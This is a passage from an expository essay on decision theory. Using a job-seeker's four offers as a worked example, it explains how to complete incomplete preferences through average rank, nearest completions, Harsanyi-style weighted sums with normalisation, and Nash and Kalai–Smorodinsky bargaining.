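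The canonical completion also does not narrow the choice among undominated options, because its top level contains exactly those options. A person who still holds all four offers is left with P, Q and R, as before.

### Average rank

Another rule ranks the options by their average position across all the strict completions, or linear extensions. *An efficient data structure for counting all linear extensions of a poset* (2017) gives a recursive way to calculate these averages. For the four jobs, the calculation starts by grouping the twelve strict completions according to which job comes last. P's average position is 2 in the six where P-minus is last and 4/3 in the six where Q or R is last, so its overall average is (6 × 2 + 6 × 4/3) / 12, or about 1.67. Q and R both average 2.5, and P-minus averages about 3.33.

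The resulting ranking puts P first, ties Q and R, and puts P-minus last. A ranking produced this way is always a completion, because if the person prefers one option to another, the preferred option comes earlier in every strict completion. The method is equivalent to a Borda election in which each strict completion counts as one vote. Deciding each pair by majority instead can fail, because the majorities can form cycles. Montes and colleagues give an example with nine options.

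Average rank appeals to researchers who have to rank things on several criteria and don't want to assign weights. Bruggemann and Voigt (2006), in *Evaluation of the pollution state in Baden-Wuerttemberg by a local analysis*, compared regions by the lead, cadmium, zinc and sulphur in low-growing plants. They counted one region as at least as polluted as another only if it scored at least as high on all four. This gave high priority to 5 of 14 regions, which were incomparable with one another. Of these five, Weinheim ranked above Pfalzgrafenweiler in 77% of the linear extensions, which could be a reason to clean up Weinheim first. *Matching on poset‐based average rank for multiple treatments* uses average rank to summarise several characteristics of the people in different groups. *Study on web pillar failure mechanism during auger mining* sorts cases into layers and then uses average rank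 within each layer.

For long lists, researchers usually estimate the averages. *The Interplay between QSAR/QSPR Studies and Partial Order Ranking* reports a simple formula:

average rank ≈ (N + 1) − (S + 1)(N + 1) / (N + 1 − U),

where N is the number of options on the list, S is the number ranked below the option in question, and U is the number incomparable with it. The formula is exact when the ordering splits into separate chains, as it does for the four jobs. For P it gives 5 − (2 × 5)/3, or 1.67. In other cases it is only approximate. For the top option in a six-option example from Montes and colleagues, it gives 1.17 when the true average is 1.21.

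### Adding options to the list

The formula uses only counts of other options. For an option that nothing beats, it simplifies to (N + 1)/(S + 2), so on a list of a given length, such an option does better if more of the others are worse versions of it.

Suppose R's employer advertises two more jobs that are identical to R except for salary. The first pays slightly less than R, and the second pays less than the first. The person ranks R above the first and the first above the second, but can't compare either with P, P-minus or Q. The average ranks change as follows.

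| Job | Original four jobs | With one worse version of R | With two worse versions of R |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1.67 | 2 | 2.33 |
| R | 2.5 | 2 | 1.75 |
| Q | 2.5 | 3 | 3.5 |
| P-minus | 3.33 | 4 | 4.67 |

R draws level with P and then overtakes it, although neither job has changed. P was above R in 8 of the 12 strict completions and is now above it in 24 of 60. An employer could therefore improve a job's standing by advertising inferior versions of it that nobody would take.

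In some settings the counts are evidence. A tennis player who has beaten ten opponents is probably better than one who has beaten only one, if opponents were assigned at random. A region that is more polluted than many others on all four measures is probably quite polluted. But somebody created the new versions of R by making R worse, so they provide no evidence about how R compares with P. Bruggemann and Voigt acknowledge that the method reduces a problem with several criteria to comparing how many objects lie above and below each object. They also warn that differences too small to be statistically significant can affect those counts.

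The canonical completion passes this test, since P, Q and R remain tied for first place, but it fails if we add an option better than P. If P's employer offers a second version of the job with a higher salary, that version joins Q and R at the top and P drops below them, although again nothing about the three jobs has changed.

Adding options that are all worse than P can change the nearest completion. Suppose P's employer adds two more inferior versions of P, one with a longer commute and one with less holiday, and the person can't rank these against each other or against P-minus. Tying P, Q and R above the three inferior versions gives an index of 216. Putting P alone above a tie of everything else gives a higher index, 224, so Q and R fall from joint first to joint last.

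Another of Nishimura and Ok's results leads to an even larger change. They consider lists of every possible pair of whole-number scores from 1 to m on two scales, where one pair ranks at least as high as another only if it scores at least as high on both scales. The only nearest completion then ranks the pairs by the sum of their scores. All four jobs appear on such a list when m is 10. If we add the other 96 pairs as hypothetical jobs, the nearest completion ranks the original four P, Q, P-minus, R, with sums of 12, 11, 10 and 8. R was joint first when only the four jobs were listed, but now ranks below P-minus.

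No rule that uses only the ordering can avoid this problem. Suppose such a rule always gave a completion and never let other options affect how it ranked a pair. If the list contained only P and Q, nothing in the ordering would distinguish them, so the rule would have to tie them. It would have to tie Q and P-minus for the same reason. But when all three are on the list, no completion can tie Q with both.

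### What symmetry settles

A defender of these rules can accept that the list matters and still argue that symmetry is the most neutral option available. If the person's ordering gives no reason to favour Q over R, treating them alike seems fairer than favouring whichever comes first alphabetically.

Symmetry rules out all but five of the 31 completions. Swapping Q and R leaves the person's ordering unchanged, so any ranking computed from that ordering alone must tie Q and R. The remaining five completions place the tied pair above P, level with P, between P and P-minus, level with P-minus, or below P-minus. The canonical completion puts the pair level with P, the bottom-up version puts it level with P-minus, and average rank puts it between the two.

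A further symmetry would decide among them. If we reverse the jobs ordering and swap the names of P and P-minus, we get the same ordering back. A rule that gives equal and opposite weight to beating an option and losing to one must therefore put Q and R in the middle, as average rank does. This is probably the best argument for average rank. But it applies to a given list, and does not explain why two unattractive jobs should lift R above P.

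Symmetry between options is also an assumption that needs defending. Nishimura and Ok (2022) state it as a separate axiom. Without it, their other axioms allow a family of distances that give the options different weights. They suggest, for example, that an analyst studying the 2020 US presidential election might give more weight to the two main tickets. Weights can change which completion is nearest. If differences involving P-minus count three times as much as the others, the canonical completion of the four jobs is at distance 9, and the ranking with P alone at the top is nearer, at distance 8.

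Nishimura and Ok propose the unweighted distance for cases where there is no prior reason to distinguish between the options. They prove that if we rank sets of opportunities only by whether one contains another, the nearest completion ranks them by how many members they have. They add that this result isn't an argument for ranking sets that way in practice, because some opportunities may matter more than others.

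The reply from symmetry is reasonable within those limits, because an analyst who knows only some of a voter's comparisons among the candidates has little else to go on. Bruggemann and Voigt suggest another use for the average-rank ordering, which is to compare it with a ranking based on someone's weights to see how much difference the weights make. Neither use requires the computed ranking to match the person's actual preferences.

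The job-seeker's case is different because they also have preferences over lotteries, which the ordering of the four jobs leaves out. These preferences limit any expected-utility completion to weighted sums of the two admissible utilities. Q and R score 3 and 4 on the first utility and 8 and 4 on the second, so their sums are equal only if the first utility gets four times the weight of the second. With those weights, P scores 42, P-minus 37, and Q and R 20 each. An expected-utility completion that ties Q and R must therefore rank both below P-minus. The canonical completion, its bottom-up version and average rank all tie Q and R but put them level with P-minus or above it, so none of the three matches any expected-utility completion of this person's preferences.

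## Averaging across admissible utilities

Every expected-utility completion of the job-seeker's preferences is a weighted sum of the admissible utilities, so choosing one means choosing weights. The economist John Harsanyi found the result behind this while studying how a society should rank policies when its members disagree.

### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, considered a society whose members each have complete preferences over lotteries. Both the members' preferences and society's satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory. According to *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, the further condition linking the two originally required only that society be indifferent between two lotteries whenever every member is.

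Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2015), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences*, state the theorem precisely. If the members' utilities are u₁, …, uₙ, the indifference condition holds exactly when society's utility has the form

u₀ = θ₁u₁ + … + θₙuₙ + γ,

where γ is a constant. Some of the weights θ may be negative. If society must also rank one lottery at least as high as another whenever every member does, no weight needs to be negative. If society must strictly prefer the first lottery whenever, in addition, at least one member strictly prefers it, all the weights can be positive.

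For one undecided person, the admissible utilities take the place of the members. The unanimity ordering ranks one lottery strictly above another when its value is at least as high under every admissible utility and higher under at least one. A completion must keep both the strict and the weak preferences, so it meets the strongest of the three conditions, and the weights are positive.

Harsanyi's own proof contained a mistake, according to Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, who give a self-contained proof. It is easy to follow for the four jobs. Let v be the utility function of any expected-utility completion, and compare two lotteries:

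- P-minus with probability 22/30, otherwise Q;
- P with probability 17/30, otherwise R.

Both have an expected score of 7.4 on the first utility and about 2.87 on the second. The unanimity ordering ranks them level, so the completion must as well, which means that

22v(P-minus) + 8v(Q) = 17v(P) + 13v(R).

The values of v for P, Q and R therefore determine its value for P-minus. For any such values, exactly one choice of a constant and two weights makes the weighted sum of the admissible utilities match them. The weighted sum satisfies the same equation as v, so it also matches v for P-minus.

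Both weights must be positive. A lottery that gives P with probability 6/7 and Q otherwise has the same first score as P-minus, 9, but a higher second score, about 2.86 against 1. The completion must rank the lottery above P-minus, which it can do only if the second utility has a positive weight. Similarly, a lottery that gives P with probability 2/3 and Q otherwise has the same second score as R but a higher first score, so the first weight must be positive too. Neither column of the table is therefore a completion by itself once lotteries are included, although each one completes the ordering of the four sure jobs.

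The argument extends to any finite number of outcomes and admissible utilities. If v were not a weighted sum of the admissible utilities with nonnegative weights, there would be two lotteries where the first has at least as high an expected utility as the second under every admissible utility, but a lower one under v. The completion would then reverse a comparison it has to keep.

The most contestable premise is that the completion satisfies independence. Peter Diamond objected to applying this premise to societies. Suppose two partners both want a prize that only one can have, and society regards the two outcomes as equally good. Independence implies that tossing a coin for the prize is no better than handing it to one of them, though many people think the coin toss is fairer. This objection is serious when the utilities belong to different people. It is much weaker for an undecided job-seeker,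 because the two columns are two ways of valuing the same person's jobs, and nobody is treated unfairly if one of them determines the choice.

### Weights for the four jobs

Only the ratio between the two weights affects the ranking, so we can let the first utility have weight w and the second 1 − w. The four jobs then score as follows:

- P: 2 + 8w
- P-minus: 1 + 8w
- Q: 8 − 5w
- R: 4

As w rises from 0 to 1, the ranking changes five times.

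| Weight on the first utility | Ranking |
|---|---|
| Below 1/4 | Q, R, P, P-minus |
| 1/4 to 3/8 | Q, P, R, P-minus |
| 3/8 to 6/13 | Q, P, P-minus, R |
| 6/13 to 7/13 | P, Q, P-minus, R |
| 7/13 to 4/5 | P, P-minus, Q, R |
| Above 4/5 | P, P-minus, R, Q |

Two jobs tie at each of the five boundaries, so the theorem reduces the 31 completions of the four-job ordering to 11, six of them strict. Equal weights give the fourth ranking in the table, with sums of 12, 11, 10 and 8, but that ranking holds only for weights from about 0.46 to 0.54.

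Q is best when the weight on the first utility is below 6/13, and P is best when it is above. R is never best, because the person prefers a coin toss between P and Q to R. R is never close to best either. P and Q tie at 6/13, where each scores about 5.69 and R scores 4, and at any other weight the better of the two scores more than 5.69. Someone who wants R as a compromise needs a different kind of rule, such as ranking jobs by their worst score, and has to give up independence.

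The least arbitrary way to set the weight is to ask the person one more question. Suppose they can say that Q is exactly as good as an even lottery between P and R. The lottery's expected scores are 7 and 3, so its weighted sum equals Q's when 8 − 5w = 3 + 4w. That gives w = 5/9 and the ranking P, P-minus, Q, R. This one answer settles every remaining comparison, including those between lotteries the person has never considered. If they can't answer this question or any like it, whoever picks a weight is adding something the person's preferences do not contain.

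### Equal weights need a common scale

Even when nothing favours either utility, equal weighting depends on an arbitrary choice of units, because a utility function over lotteries has no fixed unit. If we double every score in the second column, that utility's ranking of all lotteries is unchanged, but the sums become 19 for Q, 14 for P, 12 for R and 11 for P-minus. Q has overtaken P, and R has overtaken P-minus. Doubling the column has the same effect as reducing the first utility's weight from 1/2 to 1/3.

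Adding a constant to a column doesn't change how the jobs rank, because it raises every job's sum by the same amount. But changing a column's unit can change the ranking, and neither the person's preferences nor Harsanyi's theorem determines the unit. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2016) recount a related, decades-old objection to the theorem in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*. Harsanyi claimed to have given utilitarianism a new foundation, but Amartya Sen criticised his results as hardly relevant to social ethics. A weighted sum of functions that represent people's preferences is a sum of their welfare only if those functions also measure welfare on a common scale.

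A normalisation is a rule for choosing the units. Range normalisation subtracts a utility's lowest score from all its scores and then divides by the range (highest minus lowest), so that the worst option gets 0 and the best gets 1. Ranking options by the sum of these normalised scores is called relative utilitarianism. Amrita Dhillon and Jean-François Mertens gave an axiomatic argument for it in 1999. For the four jobs, both utilities have a range of 7, so the ranking is the same as with the original scores. The sums are 8/7 for P, 1 for Q, 6/7 for P-minus and 4/7 for R.

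Variance normalisation divides each utility by its standard deviation across the options, so that a utility does not gain influence just because its scores are more spread out. For the four jobs, the standard deviations are about 3.04 and 2.68. If we also subtract each utility's average, the sums are 0.50 for P, 0.43 for Q, −0.20 for P-minus and −0.73 for R. The ranking is again the same, but P is only narrowly ahead of Q. The first utility gets about 47% of the weight, and Q would rank first if that share were below 46%.

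Peitler and Schlag's argument that equal ranges count as equal treatment begins with polar alternatives. With two utilities, these are a pair of options, each best on one utility and worst on the other. P and Q are polar if they are the only jobs available. Suppose a rule ranked P above Q. If the rule treats the utilities alike, exchanging the two columns should not change this ranking. But exchanging the columns has the same effect as exchanging the names of the jobs, so a rule that also ignores names would have to rank Q above P. The two must therefore tie. After range normalisation, P scores 1 and 0 and Q scores 0 and 1, so a tie means that the normalised utilities have equal weight.

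The argument is more convincing for two partners than for one undecided person, because partners have a claim to an equal say. For one person, the only reason to weight two candidate ways of valuing the jobs equally is that nobody has any evidence favouring one of them.

### How the menu changes the ranking

Both normalisations depend on which options are on the list. With range normalisation, P ranks above Q exactly when the range of the second utility is more than six-sevenths of the range of the first. Changing the other options on the list can change whether this condition holds. Suppose a fifth job offers tedious work and very long hours, and scores −4 and 0 on the two utilities. It is worse than the other four jobs on both, so the person would never take it.

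| Jobs on the list | Range of first utility | Range of second utility | P's sum | Q's sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P, Q, R | 7 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| P, Q, R, P-minus | 7 | 7 | 1.14 | 1 |
| P, Q, R, P-minus, fifth job | 14 | 8 | 1.25 | 1.5 |

P and Q tie without P-minus. Adding P-minus breaks the tie in P's favour because it widens the range of second scores, so P's low second score counts for less. Adding the fifth job doubles the range of first scores and puts Q first. It also moves R slightly above P-minus (1.07 to 1.05).

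Another weakness of variance normalisation is that adding a duplicate option can change the ranking. Suppose P's employer offers a second job identical to P. This adds no new scores to the list, so range normalisation gives the same result as before. But the standard deviations change to about 3.06 and 2.50, and both copies of P fall behind Q, even though P previously ranked first.

Peitler and Schlag think some dependence on context is reasonable. They start from two conditions in Kenneth Arrow's theory of social choice. Independence of irrelevant alternatives requires that the ranking of options on a menu not depend on people's preferences about anything outside it. Menu independence requires that removing some options not change the ranking of the others. Peitler and Schlag show that no rule can satisfy both conditions and the expected utility axioms while respecting strict unanimity and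 treating individuals alike.

They argue against each condition with an example. The first, from David Pearce, concerns five children. Under one policy, four of them get 1,001 toys each and the fifth dies of an illness. Under the other, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth is cured. If we know only that four children prefer the first policy and one prefers the second, we might well choose the first. We change our minds when we learn how much is at stake for each child, which the children's preferences about other possible outcomes reveal. In the second example, from Sen, the menu affects which choice is appropriate. A guest declines the last apple in the bowl but would have taken one if there had been two.

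Peitler and Schlag's solution keeps one condition in full and weakens the other. They call an option comparable to a set of others if every individual finds it exactly as good as some lottery over the set, which may differ between individuals. A comparable option therefore does not extend anyone's range of utilities. If removing comparable options must not change the ranking, while removing others may, the only rule that meets all the conditions is the sum of utilities normalised on the menu. If preferences about comparable options outside the menu must not matter, while other preferences may, the only rule is the sum of utilities normalised on all possible options. Dhillon and Mertens characterised this second rule, but Peitler and Schlag's axioms also cover cases where some individuals have identical or opposite preferences. Both proofs assume at least 2n + 4 possible options for n individuals.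 With fewer than 2n + 1 options, other rules satisfy the same conditions.

In the job example, the first rule lets the fifth job affect the ranking, because no lottery over the other four scores as low as −4 on the first utility. P-minus can also affect the ranking, since it has the lowest second score of the original four. R cannot, because its scores lie within both ranges. Under the second rule, the ranking does not depend on which jobs are on offer, but somebody has to decide which jobs are possible. If those include jobs as bad as the fifth, Q ranks above P even if nobody offers such a job.

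Peitler and Schlag recommend the first rule for bargaining, where a fair share depends on what the parties can achieve, and the second for policymaking, where a series of decisions should be consistent. They warn that a planner who could tailor the context to each problem could justify almost any choice, so they recommend using only these two rules. That restriction seems sensible for public decisions but does not help the job-seeker much. The job-seeker has no clear boundary for "all possible jobs" and learns nothing from a hopeless offer about how much evenings at home should matter.

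Normalising can make a large difference. In one of Peitler and Schlag's examples, a firm sells to students and adults, and a government is deciding whether to let it charge the two groups different prices. Consumer surplus is the difference between what buyers are willing to pay and what they do pay. With separate prices it is $10,000 for students and $61,250 for adults, and with a single price it is $2,500 and $80,000, so the single price gives the larger total. But Peitler and Schlag normalise each group's surplus by what it would be if the firm charged only its costs. Moving to a single price then lowers the students' score from 0.25 to about 0.06 and raises the adults' from 0.25 to about 0.33. If the groups are the same size, separate prices rank higher. The ranking reverses if students make up less than about 29% of consumers.

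Peitler and Schlag also apply this approach to one person whose preferences change over time, treating the person at each date as a separate individual and adding up the normalised utilities. Suppose the person has one unit to spend over two periods and does not discount the future, but the second self doesn't care about what happened earlier. The first self's utility is c₁ + c₂ and the second self's is c₂. Both have a maximum of 1, so the sum is c₁ + 2c₂, which gives later consumption twice the weight of earlier consumption. This result depends entirely on the assumption that the second self doesn't care about the past, and Peitler and Schlag leave open whether that assumption is plausible.

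### Weights as probabilities

Another proposal treats each weight as the probability that the corresponding utility is the person's true one. This makes sense if there is an unknown fact about how the person values the jobs. An analyst with incomplete records of a client's choices might have good evidence about these probabilities, for instance from similar clients who answered more questions.

The scale problem remains even with good evidence. If each utility has probability 1/2, P has a higher expected score than Q with the original columns, but a lower one if we double the second column. A weight is the product of a probability and a unit, so different combinations of the two can give the same ranking. For example, probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3 with the second column doubled give the same ranking as even probabilities with the original columns.

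A uniform prior, the obvious default without evidence, gives every possibility the same probability, so the result depends on how we list the possibilities. Suppose we add a third column made up of one quarter of the first utility and three quarters of the second, in which P scores 4 and Q scores 6.75. Like any weighted sum of the original columns, it leaves the unanimity ordering unchanged. But with equal weights on the three columns, Q totals 17.75 and P totals 16, so Q now ranks first even though we haven't added or removed any preferences.

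Including every utility between two limits does not solve the problem. Suppose the person is sure that the first utility deserves between 1/4 and 3/4 of the weight. We could equally well describe this range by the ratio of the two weights, but a uniform prior over the ratio gives a different probability that P is better than Q than a uniform prior over the first utility's weight.

| Quantity with a uniform prior | Range | Probability that P is better than Q |
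|---|---|---|
| Weight on the first utility | 1/4 to 3/4 | 58% |
| Worth of a second-utility point, in first-utility points | 1/3 to 3 | 31% |
| Worth of a first-utility point, in second-utility points | 1/3 to 3 | 80% |

All three rows describe the same set of possible preferences, so a defender of uniform priors needs a reason beyond ignorance to prefer one description.

If the gap is due to vagueness or genuine incomparability, there is no true utility for the probabilities to describe. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2013), in *Aggregating sets of von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities*, avoid this issue by interpreting a person's set of utilities as the functions that person may have, with no further information available. A uniform prior would then add information that nobody has.

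### When the members of a group are undecided

Harsanyi assumed that every member of society has complete preferences, but two partners choosing where to live may each be undecided as well as disagree with each other. In the 2015 paper, Danan and colleagues give each member, and society, a set of utilities instead of one. They still require society to rank one lottery at least as high as another whenever every member does. Under a technical condition, which can always be met when finitely many utilities represent each member's preferences, every utility in society's set is then a weighted sum of utilities, one from each member's set.

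Society's preferences can be complete even if none of its members' are. To get a complete ranking, somebody has to choose a utility for each partner and the weights between them. If the job table described only one of the partners, the couple would need one weight to combine its two columns and another to combine the partners. When society's preferences remain incomplete, the weights between members may depend on which utilities are chosen. Danan and colleagues give an example in which society gives a member a weight of 1/4 when using one of that member's utilities and 3/4 when using another.

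Their weaker condition, which concerns only indifference, allows two of a member's utilities to enter the sum, one with a positive weight and the other with a negative weight. In one example, society's utility is the first member's utility plus twice one of the second member's utilities, minus another of the second member's utilities. Few people would say this sum respects the second member's preferences.

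In the 2013 paper, Danan and colleagues add two requirements. A single rule must cover every possible combination of members' utility sets, and society's utilities for two options may depend only on the members' utilities for those two (a version of independence of irrelevant alternatives). They show that society can then no longer resolve its members' indecision. If one partner values a move at exactly 5, and the other's admissible utilities for it range from 2 to 6, adding them with equal weights gives a range from 7 to 11. The only way to remove the spread is to give the undecided partner no weight.

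The same result applies to a group of one, and so to any general rule for completing a person's preferences. Suppose three admissible utilities give options x and y the scores (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Danan and colleagues' conditions imply that the value a rule gives x can depend only on the range of x's scores, which here is 0 to 1. Averaging gives x a value of 1/3, but it would give x 1/2 if there were only two admissible utilities, with scores (0, 0) and (1, 1), even though x's range would be the same. Using the midpoint of the range instead would satisfy this condition but conflict with expected utility. The midpoint is 1/2 for both x and y, but 1/4 for an even lottery between them, because the lottery's scores are 0, 1/2 and 1/2. Expected utility would require the lottery's value to be 1/2.

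Anyone who wants a complete ranking must therefore give up one of the conditions. Relative utilitarianism violates independence of irrelevant alternatives because its units depend on other options. Danan and colleagues suggest relaxing the expected utility axioms for society.

In *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, Kurata and Nakamura (2026) question whether society should resolve its members' indecision. The usual unanimity condition applies only when everyone makes a comparison. Suppose some voters think policy A is better than policy B and the rest can't decide. They don't all agree that A is better, but none of them thinks B is at least as good as A. Kurata and Nakamura propose that society should respect this second kind of agreement, so that if no member thinks one lottery is at least as good as another, society shouldn't either.

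They prove that this principle has a consistent solution for incomplete tastes if there are two outcomes that every admissible utility of every member ranks the same way. Whichever utility is picked from each member's set, society's set must contain a weighted sum of the utilities picked. Combined with the usual unanimity condition, the principle guarantees that if all members have the same set of utilities, up to their units and constants, society has that set too. The 2015 conditions alone would let society discard most of it.

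The solution works because society's preferences are allowed to stay incomplete. If every member finds two lotteries incomparable, then under the principle society cannot rank either one at least as high as the other, so a complete social ranking is impossible. Someone who accepts the principle for a group of one would have to reject every completion of an incomplete ordering. This is a good reason not to attribute a completed ranking to the people it was built from, but a weaker reason against using one when a choice has to be made, as when a couple who cannot rank two flats must still rent one.

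When members are unsure about probabilities instead of tastes, the principle leads to an impossibility. Kurata and Nakamura (2025) illustrate this in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* with two politicians, Ann and Bob, considering a reform. The status quo gives each a utility of 0. The reform gives Ann 30 and Bob −70 in one state, and the reverse in the other. Both think the probability of the first state is between 0.2 and 0.8. At 0.8, the reform's expected utility is 10 for Ann, and at 0.2, it is 10 for Bob. Neither can therefore say that the status quo is at least as good as the reform, so under the principle society cannot say so either. But their utilities from the reform add up to −40 in both states, so with equal weights the status quo is better whatever the probability.

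The agreement between Ann and Bob is spurious, because each relies on a different probability. Kurata and Nakamura prove that the conflict is general when, for each member, there are two outcomes that only that member cares about. Society can then give positive weight to more than one member's tastes only if those members share a single probability distribution. Otherwise one member's tastes determine society's. Sharing a range of probabilities, as Ann and Bob do, is not enough.

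Their remedy is to apply the principle only where the members' tastes do not conflict. Society may then count everyone's tastes, but it still cannot always have complete preferences. Suppose Ann and Bob have the same tastes. If Ann thinks the probability of the first state is between 0.6 and 0.8 and Bob thinks it is between 0.2 and 0.3, society can adopt any single probability from 0.3 to 0.6, because it will lie between whichever probabilities Ann and Bob settle on. If both accept everything from 0.2 to 0.8, no single probability works, because society's would have to be 0.2 if both settled on 0.2 and 0.8 if both settled on 0.8.

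## Bargaining and voting among admissible utilities

A weighted sum of the admissible utilities needs a common unit, but two people can often strike a bargain without measuring one's satisfaction against the other's. Each only has to know which deals they prefer. Some philosophers have therefore suggested treating each utility like a party to a negotiation. They developed the idea mainly for moral uncertainty, where a person is unsure which of several moral theories is right. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, model the theories as the parties, and the same model fits the job-seeker's two ways of valuing a job. Voting needs even less information, because it uses only each utility's ranking of the options.

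### The Nash solution

A bargaining problem consists of a set of possible results, each with a utility for every party, and a disagreement point, which is what each party gets if they fail to agree. In 1950 John Nash proposed choosing the result with the largest product of gains over that point. With two utilities and a disagreement point (d₁, d₂), the Nash solution maximises

(u₁(x) − d₁)(u₂(x) − d₂).

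If disagreement gives 0 on both utilities, the products are 24 for Q, 20 for P, 16 for R and 9 for P-minus. Doubling the second column doubles all four products, so their order stays the same. Adding a constant to a column moves the disagreement point by the same amount, so the gains don't change.

Nash showed that his solution is the only one that satisfies four axioms. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, list them in roughly this form:

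- Scale invariance: changing the unit or zero point of a party's utility does not change the solution.
- Pareto optimality: no available result is better than the solution for one party and at least as good for the others.
- Symmetry: parties in identical positions get the same utility.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: removing results that the parties did not choose does not change what they choose.

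Unlike Arrow's condition of the same name, the last axiom concerns changes in the set of options.

The theorem assumes that the parties can agree on lotteries, and the job example illustrates its proof. The best available lotteries mix P and Q, and their expected scores lie on the line 6u₁ + 7u₂ = 74. The proof first solves a larger problem that contains every pair of nonnegative scores on or below this line. Multiplying the first utility by 6 and the second by 7 makes this larger problem symmetric, so symmetry and Pareto optimality select the point where each rescaled utility is 37. By scale invariance, the solution in the original units is 37/6 and 37/7, or about 6.17 and 5.29. The job-seeker can get exactly these expected scores from a lottery that gives P with probability 19/42 and Q otherwise. Since this lottery is available in the actual problem, the last axiom makes it the solution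 there too.

The Nash product therefore ranks some lotteries above each of their prizes. A fair coin toss between P and Q has a product of 32.5, compared with 20 for P and 24 for Q. Expected utility theory never allows this, so the product does not give an expected-utility completion. The product ranks the four sure jobs in the same order as a weighted sum with a weight between 1/4 and 3/8 on the first utility, but no weighted sum matches its ranking of the lotteries. Nash's axioms also concern only which result the parties select from a set, so they do not support using the products to rank the rejected jobs.

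Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that maximising the product is the same as maximising the sum of the logarithms of the gains, which favours options that do reasonably well on every utility, but they doubt that it does so in the right way. Suppose a donor is torn between a charity for poverty and one for animal welfare, and that on each moral theory, value is proportional to the money its preferred charity receives. The Nash product is then the same for splitting the budget equally as for tossing a coin to decide which charity gets all of it. Few people drawn to splitting the budget would be just as happy to toss the coin. Likewise, the lottery between P and Q counts as a compromise, although the job-seeker will end up with either P's long hours or Q's dull work.

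### Equal relative gains

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt report an objection to Nash's last axiom from Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, who suggested that the most a party could hope for may affect what that party should accept. Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed a solution of this kind in 1975. It gives each party the same proportion of its largest possible gain:

(u₁(x) − d₁) / (m₁ − d₁) = (u₂(x) − d₂) / (m₂ − d₂),

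where m₁ and m₂ are the highest utilities that the two parties could get from any result that leaves neither worse off than disagreement. None of the four sure jobs makes the two proportions equal, but we can choose the job whose smaller proportion is largest.

| Job | Share of largest gain, first utility | Share of largest gain, second utility | Smaller share |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
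| Q | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| P | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| P-minus | 0.90 | 0.125 | 0.125 |

This ranks R first, which no weighted sum can do. R's advantage disappears if the person may choose by lottery, because choosing P with probability 14/29 and Q otherwise achieves about 64% of the largest gain on each utility.

Kalai and Smorodinsky replaced Nash's last axiom with monotonicity, which requires that a party not lose when the set of results expands in its favour. The Nash solution can violate this. Suppose the parties may choose any lottery over results that score (0, 1), (1, 0) and (0.75, 0.75), and disagreement gives each zero utility. The Nash solution is (0.75, 0.75). Now add a result that scores (1, 0.7). For any utility the first party gets, the second can get at least as much as before. But the Nash solution moves to the new result, and the second party's utility falls to 0.7. The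 Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives both parties about 0.77.

The drawback of monotonicity is that options nobody would choose can change the result. Suppose a fifth job offers fascinating work but no free time, and scores 20 on the first utility and 0 on the second. Its smaller share is zero, so it comes last, but it halves every other job's share on the first utility. R's smaller share falls to 0.2 and P's remains 0.25, so P now comes first. Q still ranks first by the Nash product. Two partners might accept this drawback because, without monotonicity, one of them could lose out when the options improved in their favour and would then have a complaint, but an undecided job-seeker has no such partner to consider.

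### Choosing a disagreement point

Bargaining still requires weights, even though it does not require common units. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use a version of the Nash product that raises each gain to the power of the person's credence in the corresponding theory. A theory with more credence then has more influence, and splitting a theory into two identical copies that share its credence does not affect the result. With a disagreement point of (0, 0), P overtakes Q when the first utility has more than about 54% of the weight.

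With equal weights, the ranking still depends on the disagreement point (d₁, d₂), so an arbitrary choice of that point replaces the arbitrary choice of units. If both jobs exceed the point on both utilities, P has a higher product than Q exactly when 6d₁ − 7d₂ is greater than 4. Moving the point from (0, 0) to (2, 0) puts P first, with Q and R tied at 8 and P-minus at 7.

In a real negotiation, the disagreement point is a matter of fact, such as what two partners would do if they could not agree on a city. But moral theories bargain only metaphorically, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt see no obvious fact about what would happen if the theories failed to agree. The candidates they consider, without settling on one, include an external point such as doing nothing, the worst available score on each utility, and a "random dictator" lottery that selects one theory to follow, with probabilities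 equal to the person's credences. For the four jobs, with equal weights, the choice of disagreement point changes which job ranks first.

| Disagreement point | Scores | Best sure job |
|---|---|---|
| Zero on both utilities | (0, 0) | Q |
| A current job with these scores | (2, 0) | P |
| Lowest score among all four jobs | (3, 1) | P |
| Lowest score among undominated jobs | (3, 2) | R |
| Coin toss between P and Q | (6.5, 5) | None is at least as good on both |

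Among the undominated jobs, the lowest second score is 2, but P-minus lowers it to 1. Including this job, which nobody would take, therefore changes the choice from R to P. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt object to this kind of effect with an example about grants. A philanthropist is torn between counting the welfare of all sentient creatures and counting only human welfare. On these two views, cash transfers score 10 and 10, vegan leaflets 20 and 0, and eradicating a local disease 15 and 9. With equal weights and the lowest scores as the disagreement point, the Nash solution is to eradicate the disease. If someone also applies for a grant to test random chemicals on rats, scoring −50 and 0, the solution changes to cash transfers, whose gains over the disagreement point have a product of 600, against 585 for eradicating the disease.

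They suggest avoiding this by taking the lowest scores only from undominated options, though they note that the same remedy works for normalised sums. It seems right that a hopeless application should not affect the choice among the others. But the remedy only determines which options to ignore, and gives no reason to treat the worst remaining scores as the outcome of failing to agree.

The most natural real fallback is the person's current job, which they will keep if they refuse every offer. But it is hard to see why that job should affect the choice between P and Q once they have decided to leave. If the current job is interesting, both P and Q gain less on the first utility, but Q's gain shrinks by a larger proportion. The product of the gains then shifts towards P, even though the person's view of the two offers has not changed.

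### The moral parliament

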